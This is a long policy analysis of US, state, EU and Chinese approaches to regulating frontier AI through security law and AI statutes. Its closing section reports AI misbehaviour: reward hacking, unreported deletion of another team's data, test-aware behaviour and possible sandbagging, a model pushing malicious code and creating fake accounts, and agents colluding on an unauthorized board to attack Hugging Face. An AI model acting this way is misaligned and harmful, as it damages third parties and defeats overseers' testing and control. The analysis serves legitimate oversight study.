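The MONITOR Act would create a true licensing requirement, because developers would need approval to release an advanced model. No law now requires developers in general to get approval, so Hashim and colleagues go a bit far when they think the Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

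The draft SAFE AI Act deals most directly with misalignment. It would make a developer liable for its model's unintended actions against others, so a victim like Hugging Face wouldn't have to prove that anyone at the lab intended a break-in. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models build their successors without people in charge.

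*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The bill includes civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency powers would be available almost at once, but most of the other measures would take effect after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in early 2027, its safety standards might not apply until the second half of 2028. Until then, the government would mainly have a faster and legally firmer way to stop a model, without the routine testing that might identify which models to stop.

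The Senate draft's treatment of misalignment is less clear. A duty to prevent catastrophic risks could cover a model escaping control, but Cruz has said the talks are about biological and nuclear threats. If the final text listed only those threats, a developer could meet its duty of care without studying whether its models follow its instructions.

All three House and Schiff proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call, Trahan argued that the public could see AI safety work done there, whereas security agencies would keep it hidden. But Commerce may not shield the work from secrecy or political pressure. It sent the June letter, and PBS News reports concerns about the independence of its AI testing center. Moving the work to Commerce would not by itself protect such a center, but a statute could do so by defining its duties and making its director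 harder to remove.

Other members of Congress would give the power to security agencies. A bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in. Their bill would be a dedicated AI statute, but a security department would carry it out rather than a civilian regulator.

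Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. Their bill, U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), is meant to give Congress test results on which to base later rules. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

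*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) also borrows from nuclear and biological safety. It proposes published hazard levels for AI, with stronger safeguards at each higher level. The levels would cover loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. A security framework can therefore cover misalignment if its drafters choose to include it.

A narrower bill, described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can carry out AI research on their own. The American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, would add mandatory requirements beyond the June order's voluntary framework, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. It has received much less attention than the proposals from Trahan, Schiff and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors.

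### Amodei's proposal and the charge of capture

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shown to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would look for such risks, and labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would override some state laws.

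Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Although no current statute gives officials a general power to block releases, the June letter took two models off the market without any finding about deaths or damage. A law that permits blocking only above a high threshold could protect a developer from such action, particularly if courts read it as replacing older powers.

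That helps a developer facing an arbitrary order, but it is a problem if a model is dangerous in a way that officials can't yet prove. An imminent risk of 50 deaths is hard to demonstrate before anyone has died, especially when the danger comes from a model's hidden aims. Anthropic told Politico that the bill contained "sensible policies" the company had advocated since June.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed broader rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs, and to let the government block risky training as well as releases. After developing a much stronger model, a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, so that people have time to find out whether the model can be trusted with that work. Amodei opposes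 a general pause.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had opposed the May draft of the executive order, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry controls its own regulation for private benefit, for example by supporting rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

The charge has some merit. Anthropic's October draft would have limited the government's power over Anthropic, overridden some state rules and let labs pay their own examiners. Even a demanding law can help established companies if investors conclude that no newcomer could comply with it.

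The objection is weaker against the November plan, though. A power to block training and a compulsory wait would burden the few labs with the strongest models most, including Anthropic. Congress can also exempt small companies, as the FRONTIER Act's tiers mostly do. The informal system that Sacks helped to defend is open to favoritism too. It is better to judge a bill by what it requires and who enforces it than by who proposed it.

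### A different answer in each jurisdiction

The US federal government acts on frontier models mainly through security powers, mostly because Congress has passed no alternative, and no federal AI statute has had a comparable effect. The evidence is strong, but there is little of it beyond the June letter and the limited launch of GPT-5.6, both of which involved closed models from American companies.

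Trump has defended relying on existing law. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he posted in September, according to Roll Call. Pending bills will lapse in early January. Democrats will then control Congress, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that new AI legislation would have to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so federal AI law could easily stay the same through 2028 unless Trump decides he wants a new law.

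Unlike the federal government, the states have no export controls or intelligence agencies with which to pressure a developer, so they rely mainly on statutes like SB 53 and general laws like the ones California is using against OpenAI. SB 53 gives the largest American developers enforceable duties that no federal security power imposes, including duties about loss of control. It places standing obligations on more developers than the June letter does, but has had much less visible effect on releases.

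In the European Union, the main route is the AI Act, not cybersecurity law. The Act gives the Commission direct authority over frontier models, including the power to recall them, while European cybersecurity law mostly protects networks and products. The Act is still unproven in practice, but the other law that has most influenced model releases is privacy law. Britain has no frontier AI statute and no record of using security powers to hold back a model, so it doesn't yet have a clear main route.

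Outside the United States, China is the strongest example of security law serving as the main route into regulating AI. Since 2023, its regulators have decided when public chatbots can launch, under rules based largely on cybersecurity and data law. A standing registration process covers the whole class of services, so a Chinese developer knows before building a chatbot that it will need approval. Anthropic and OpenAI did not have that notice in June.

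## The case for security law: speed and legitimacy

When Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, American officials had no standing process like China's for deciding which AI products could launch. Supporters of security law argue that the government had no time to wait for Congress to create one, and that the powers it used instead were legitimate.

The argument from speed is that dangerous abilities appear in new models faster than Congress can legislate, officials can use security powers immediately, and early action prevents irreversible harm.

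### How long each measure took

AI models change faster than federal law. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's hacking abilities within about a month. In an interview with Tews, the law professor Kevin Frazier cited a colleague's count of roughly six new models in 90 days. But this pace is a reason for Congress to give officials emergency powers in advance, not to forgo legislation. Congress wouldn't need to pass a law for each model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the commerce secretary suspend future models.

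Officials also put their security measures into effect much sooner than legislators did their AI statutes.

| Measure | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| June letter to Anthropic | June 12, 2026: Commerce sends the letter | Same day: Anthropic switches off both models | Hours |
| Voluntary framework | June 2, 2026: Trump signs the order | August 1, 2026: officials finish the framework | 60 days |
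| November chip rule | November 16, 2026: BIS files the rule | November 19, 2026: the rule takes effect | 3 days |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025: introduction in the state senate | January 1, 2026: the law takes effect | Just under a year |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | April 2021: the Commission proposes the Act | August 2, 2026: the Commission can enforce them | Over five years |

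This comparison favors the June letter because it leaves out the time Congress spent on the law behind it. Congress passed that law, the Export Control Reform Act, in August 2018 as part of the annual defense bill, almost eight years before the letter. Any regulator that already holds a power can use it quickly. In 2023, for example, Italy's privacy regulator got ChatGPT withdrawn with only an order under data protection law.

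The European figure is high partly because the Commission proposed the AI Act before ChatGPT existed and lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later. California was much quicker, although Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

### Fast orders and slow agreement

The June letter took effect within hours, but Anthropic and the Commerce Department needed eighteen days to settle the dispute behind it. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS, had to explain the basis for the letter. According to S&P Global (2026), he would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler said the letter was based on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessing models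 was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing center.

In August, the letter from Senator Gillibrand's office still described the original reason as "an undisclosed national security concern". The department could act within a day largely because it didn't have to convince anyone else that the danger was real.

Officials met their 60-day deadline for the voluntary framework, but apparently didn't settle what counts as a state-of-the-art model or a national security risk. Frazier had also pointed out that the order doesn't specify whether developers should allow 30 calendar days or 30 business days for testing, a difference of almost two weeks.

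The chip rule took effect three days after it was filed, but the law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, called it "long-awaited". Eighteen months earlier, BIS had announced that it was abandoning the previous administration's chip rule, and in January the House had passed its own bill on remote access. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, described the new rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. Morrison Foerster mentioned predictions of intense congressional oversight. Political pressure probably influenced the timing more than the ease of issuing a rule did.

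Officials can reverse a quickly made rule just as easily. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended some export restrictions to affiliates of companies on its blacklists. About six weeks later, it suspended the rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027. A company that rushed to comply would have spent money on a rule that has applied only briefly.

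Officials also don't always use the fast powers they have. As of July, BIS had added no companies to its main export blacklist since October 2025. S&P Global cites a CSIS finding that this was the longest gap since 2008.

The claim that early action prevents irreversible harm is the hardest to test. The government has not shown publicly that the letter prevented an attack, and it would have trouble doing so even if the letter did prevent one. The claim is plausible for hacking, because a hospital can't undo the theft of its patient records. But acting by mistake also does harm. If Fable 5's jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, customers lost an important tool for eighteen days and gained very little protection.

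### The December cryptography disclosures

The best case for the security route came in December 2026 and concerned cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep bank logins, private messages and software updates safe. Engineers already knew that a powerful quantum computer could one day break many of these methods, and NIST had published "post-quantum" replacements designed to resist such attacks.

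In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. Before the announcement, both companies told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

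The government's public response had begun three days earlier. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive federal networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. A June executive order had given agencies until 2035 to finish the move, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The Office of the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA assured the public in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

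Eight large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for faster upgrades (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own upgrades forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

Security agencies were well suited to this problem. Publishing the details for comment could have shown attackers how to exploit the weaknesses, and the NSA employs mathematicians who can check such a discovery in secret. The facts were also easier to agree on than in June, because experts can verify a mathematical weakness, while the seriousness of a jailbreak is partly a matter of judgment. Nobody had to force a company to do anything it opposed.

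The agencies could respond quickly in December because they also had a remedy ready. NIST, a civilian agency, had spent about eight years choosing the first post-quantum standards through an open competition in which cryptographers around the world tried to break the candidates.

The public warning went less well. Anthropic had published separate research on post-quantum cryptography on November 30, and many people confused it with the warning. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a "chaotic rollout" that left even cybersecurity experts struggling to judge the danger. Bitcoin lost more than 20 percent of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). On December 3, experts were still saying there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government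 encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, blames the secrecy. Neither the government nor the two labs named the affected algorithms, and Soghoian understands that the people who know have had to promise silence. Outsiders had to guess. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected, while a former NSA official thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian fears that frightened organizations will rush their upgrades and break important systems.

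Some secrecy was sensible, since naming an algorithm shows attackers where to look. But the NSA also published a list of encryption methods that sensitive networks should remove, and at least one prominent cryptographer used it to infer which kind was weak. A capable foreign intelligence service could presumably do the same, but a small company deciding what to replace first probably could not, so the secrecy may have hindered defenders more than attackers.

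### From repairs to research

The NSA also asked the labs to stop looking for more weaknesses. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic's AI-powered cryptography research had been on hold since October and that Google's came nearly to a standstill in November. OpenAI paused its work too. The agency is now considering three lasting restrictions:

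- security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work
- a "first look" for the NSA at any significant discovery
- limits on how well commercial models can find weaknesses for their users

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or who would enforce them. Anthropic and OpenAI have already said they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. If they are doing so because the NSA wanted it, a security agency has influenced what commercial models can do, without issuing a rule or a letter.

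Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports letting the government decide because it has "such a strong interest" in encryption. But OpenAI's joint statement with Anthropic approvingly cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". According to Wheatley, some experts think the best Chinese models are only about 90 days behind the American ones.

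If that estimate is right, a short pause could still be worthwhile, because it would give network owners a few months to start their upgrades. A permanent restriction would be harder to defend, because foreign labs could find the next weakness while the American labs that might have warned everyone were waiting for clearances.

### Legal authority and its limits

A use of power can be legitimate in three senses: officials have legal authority for it, they follow a fair procedure, or the people it affects accept it.

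In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress gave the Commerce Department broad powers, including the power to take any action "necessary" to carry out the act, unless another law prohibits it. Supporters of the security route argue that an official who uses those powers is carrying out a decision by elected legislators. The objection is that Congress delegated power over exports, and the department's claim that using a hosted model is an export is doubtful.

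At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward for the voluntary review. Kessler pointed to the "tools at our disposal" for limiting the spread of models and said companies now understood that BIS could use them against a developer that didn't follow the path in the June order.

Trump's order disclaims any licensing requirement, but at a hearing the head of BIS offered export controls as a reason to take part in the review. That answer is the clearest official support so far for Conner's view that the review works as a license. It isn't a policy, but a developer's lawyers should take it seriously.

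The legal basis for the NSA's possible restrictions on research is even less certain. Reuters notes that the Commerce Department has historically been the agency guarding against the spread of American cryptography, and that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

Supporters also point out that security agencies hold classified knowledge that legislators and companies lack. This is a good reason to involve the NSA in cryptography, but a weaker reason for the June letter, because Kessler said model assessment belonged to CAISI, whose tests are unclassified.

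The NSA also has conflicting interests. It protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so an unpatched weakness can be useful to it. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew about the weaknesses that the labs found. Only people with access to classified information can answer that, but the NSA would face the same conflict whenever it got a first look at a discovery.

### What a court can review

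A company that thinks an agency has treated it unfairly can normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions. In 2021, for example, a judge stopped the Pentagon from treating the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a military company because the evidence looked too weak.

Anthropic could not have used that claim to challenge the June letter, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the chapter on judicial review.

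A court can still consider whether an agency has gone entirely beyond its statute, which is roughly what the customer Legion LegalTech alleged in June. Such claims rarely succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared them to "a Hail Mary pass", a desperate last-minute throw in American football.

A developer could also ignore the letter and wait for the department to seek a fine, since the export statute guarantees a formal hearing before a civil penalty. But willful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would risk that to test a legal theory.

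Constitutional claims also remain. In 2014, the D.C. Circuit ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to give up wind farms near a Navy site. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that Ralls still had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. Anthropic could have claimed the same right. The government would have answered that it needed to act urgently and that nobody has a constitutional right to export.

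Free speech might be a better argument against limits on cryptography research. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export controls that kept him from publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favor in 1999. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision, so the panel's ruling lends the argument some support but is not binding.

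Judges usually defer to the government's predictions about national security. In January 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok, it gave substantial weight to the government's concerns about what China might do with Americans' data. Deference has limits, as Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic in August showed, but the D.C. Circuit then accepted much of the Pentagon's account of the same dispute, so a developer can't predict whether its judge will defer.

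Government requests are the hardest measures to challenge in court. If a lab pauses its research because the NSA asks it to, a court has no order to strike down. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. A researcher whose employer withheld a paper could rely on that decision, but would first have to prove that the request amounted to a threat.

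### Private letters and a secret framework

Because so little review is available afterward, a fair procedure beforehand matters more. The Commerce Department sent the June letter without a published standard, public comment or review by other departments. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed it and said the law did not require them to.

The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but according to Kessler, an is-informed letter doesn't need their formal approval. A routine application can therefore get more scrutiny within the government than a letter that shuts down two major AI products.

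Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that officials increasingly make policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models.

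He makes a reasonable point about the number of rules, but he doesn't answer Meeks's complaint. Developers would learn more from a single published standard than from a dozen private letters. An emergency can excuse acting before a hearing, but it doesn't explain why officials still hadn't published a standard almost six months later.

The voluntary framework raises a similar problem. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organizations asked Trump on September 9 to publish the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. This is a sensible compromise, because the NSA could keep its test questions classified and still tell developers what happens during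 the 30 days, who makes each decision and how to dispute it.

The groups also warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench their models and encourage regulatory capture. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that officials had largely excluded smaller and open-source developers from the preview. A company that knows the terms can plan its launches around them. It might also gain from public praise if, as Frazier imagined, an administration publicly congratulated one company for taking part and criticized another for staying out.

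On the other hand, large developers bear most of the burden. Anthropic and OpenAI had products restricted or delayed in June, while the framework reportedly exempts open models. The secrecy probably hurts a small company with a strong closed model most, because it may need the review but cannot prepare for it.

### Whether similar models got similar treatment

The charge of arbitrariness is partly about consistency. If officials restrict one model because of its hacking ability, they should treat comparable models the same way or explain the difference. The five senators asked for "consistent, risk-based treatment" of developers whose models have similar capabilities.

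Three cases from 2026 allow a rough test. The Commerce Department placed a binding export control on Fable 5 after a tester found a jailbreak. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a limited preview of GPT-5.6 and received no export control letter. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold but that it would soon release the model broadly, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Only trusted testers would get Astra's most powerful hacking capabilities at first. There is no sign that the government placed an export control on Astra.

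This looks inconsistent on capability alone, but the cases differ in other ways. OpenAI held back the riskiest parts of Astra before release, whereas Fable 5 was already public when the tester got around its safeguards. OpenAI also accepted the government's request in June, while Sacks says Anthropic refused one.

Cooperation can be a legitimate reason for different treatment, because a model is less dangerous if its developer fixes flaws promptly. Officials can also use it to disguise favoritism, particularly when the Pentagon is in a dispute with the company that gets the harsher treatment. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the government's assessments of the three models. Officials have given the public little reason to believe they apply one standard to everyone, though the evidence doesn't prove that they singled out Anthropic unfairly.

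### Foreign staff, allies and network defenders

Foreign researchers at American labs have the most to lose from these measures. The June letter barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using its two newest models. The NSA's clearance requirement could go further, because the government generally grants clearances only to US citizens. Wheatley reports that experts worry foreign researchers might be unable to continue work they had written themselves.

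Allied governments also have reason to worry. The June letter made no exception for them, and the senators warned that allies might doubt whether American models would be available when needed.

Network defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks and to Fable 5 for eighteen days. New limits on cryptography could affect them too, because a bank that asks a model to find weaknesses in its own encryption makes much the same request as an attacker. Developers might reduce this problem by giving verified defenders wider access, though someone would have to decide who qualifies.

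The government's public replies have dealt mainly with the need to act. Kessler defended the June letter as a judgment about risk. Caputo and colleagues report that in December Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" to national security and reminded the companies of their promises in the September accord. Neither answer explains why the June letter had to cover citizens of close allies.

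### Who accepts the security route

Security measures have won support from people who oppose broader AI rules. Trump revoked Biden's AI order and resisted state regulation, but he also signed his own order. *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes that order as his administration's most significant step toward federal oversight of AI. Trump left wider safety questions to the September accord. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

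This suggests that a president who dislikes regulation will accept a security measure more readily than a general safety law, but it doesn't show that voters feel the same way. California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on catastrophic AI risk, so broader rules can win legislative majorities.

Even groups that welcomed the security route have objected to how officials used it. On May 11, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) praised the administration's reported plan to screen frontier models before release and cited the security risks Mythos had revealed. Four months later, the same group led the coalition that wanted the framework made public.

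Anthropic took a similar position on the day it received the June letter. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to create a process that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

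## Misalignment and other risks that involve no attacker

Even a fast and fair process helps only with the dangers that officials look for. Critics of the security route argue that it makes officials look for attackers when the danger may be the model itself. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Officials who apply security law look for an adversary, an asset to protect and access that nobody authorized.
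2. Misalignment needs no adversary. A model can pursue an unintended aim on its own, sometimes with access that its developer gave it.
3. A test of hacking ability measures what a model can do, not what it tends to do.
4. Therefore a dangerous model can pass such a test, and a safe one can fail it.

The first premise is broadly true but has exceptions. CISA's unfinished incident-reporting rule would cover a break-in that no person directed, and President Biden's reporting order, since revoked, mentioned models that evade human control.

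The order's review ends without a verdict, so "pass" and "fail" are loose terms here. The important points are which models officials examine and what they examine them for.

### Ability and tendency

Hacking ability and the tendency to misbehave can vary separately, which gives four kinds of model.

| | Rarely misbehaves | Often misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong hacker** | The order covers it. The main danger is misuse. | The order covers it, but the benchmark doesn't measure the tendency. |
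| **Weak hacker** | The order leaves it out, with little lost. | The order leaves it out, although it can do harm with any access people give it. |

If a model is good at hacking but behaves well, flagging it is a false alarm only about misalignment. Criminals could still misuse it, so officials have good reason to examine it. A model that hacks equally well but behaves badly is a harder case, because it could get the same score on the benchmark. Officials would prepare for attacks by people who use the model but might learn nothing about attacks it would start itself.

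An AI agent that is weak at hacking can also do damage without breaking into anything. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. It had permission to use the storage area, so a security officer looking for an intruder would not have found one.

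That test comes from the security startup Gray Swan, which in December 2026 began publishing how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking, and it includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Each model works through 25 scenarios several times. The rates below come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

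| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Astra, the model that cheated least, is probably one of the best on the list at hacking, since OpenAI rated an earlier Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated almost eighty times as often, belongs to Google's line of smaller, cheaper models. A hacking threshold would therefore very likely cover Astra and might well leave out Gemini 3.8 Flash. Nobody outside the government can check this, because the threshold is secret.

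Several open models, which the August framework reportedly exempts, were also among the worst, according to InternetUA. They came from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot.

Cheating on a chore is much less serious than attacking a company, and a different set of 25 scenarios might rank the models differently. But cheating may lead to worse behavior. InternetUA also mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehavior.

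The tendency can also change from one model to the next. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and that newer models behaved better. If one of those newer models is also better at hacking, a hacking benchmark will rank it as more dangerous than Mythos 5 despite its better behavior.

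OpenAI's models show a less consistent pattern. Before the release of GPT-6 Astra, AISI tested it in hacking exercises where another AI model simulated all the systems and people it dealt with. AISI switched off the filters that normally block attacks. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra got Gray Swan's best score for honesty on ordinary tasks. OpenAI may have improved the model in between, or a model may follow the rules on ordinary tasks but break them in hacking exercises. Either way, a regulator would need to run several tests on each new version, because no single score captures how a model tends to behave.

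### Models that suspect a test

Tests of a model's tendencies can be unreliable because the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In 96 percent of runs during a pre-release AISI test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation. AISI published the finding with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which states that "alignment is not solved".

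Suppose a model never breaks the rules when it suspects a test, but otherwise breaks them in one job out of ten. If testers give it 1,000 jobs and it suspects a test in 960 of them, it will break the rules in about four of the remaining 40, and the testers will report a rate of about 0.4 percent. Customers, whose jobs don't look like tests, could see a rate of 10 percent.

Mythos 5.2 may not behave differently when it suspects a test. A model can consider the possibility of a test without believing it, or believe it and still behave normally. Anthropic wants its models to act the same way whether or not they think anyone is watching. It used tools that read a model's internal activity to judge whether test awareness had shaped a real choice, and found signs of this in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But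 cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offered little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Suspicion can make a model behave worse, as AISI found in July 2026. It had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted.

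The institute then recreated the exercise in simulation to find out why this had happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often decided its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise testers to count bad behavior as evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that it thought nothing was real.

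XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. The two explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. If two organizations with close access to the models can't settle this, a government reviewer probably couldn't do so in 30 days.

Limited testing time is a problem even when models don't know they are being tested. Outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them, as the researcher Theo Bearman points out in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Developers can miss things too. Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July and found three cases in which its models had entered real outside systems. In August it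 found a fourth, in transcripts the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that this break-in happened in January.

The NSA's benchmark is less exposed to these problems because testers can see whether an attack worked, regardless of what the model believed. But a model could still fail on purpose to avoid scrutiny, which is another reason to trust a low score less than a high one.

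### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many of those with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed that other agents were running at the same time, and began leaving messages for them.

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spend six days on its premises studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents directed the work of hundreds of others, and some risked ruining their own scores to get information for the group.

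The agents were all trying to get a passing score on tasks they couldn't do. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI had no such check in place. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

About 700 agents took part, including more than 90 percent of those that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand. METR found that the agents recognized the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

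OpenAI had asked the agents to hack within a test, but they chose a target outside it, Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack it, and no outsider had taken control of them. This was an alignment failure, but Hugging Face experienced it as an ordinary intrusion. OpenAI blamed a systemic failure of both alignment and security, according to Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*.

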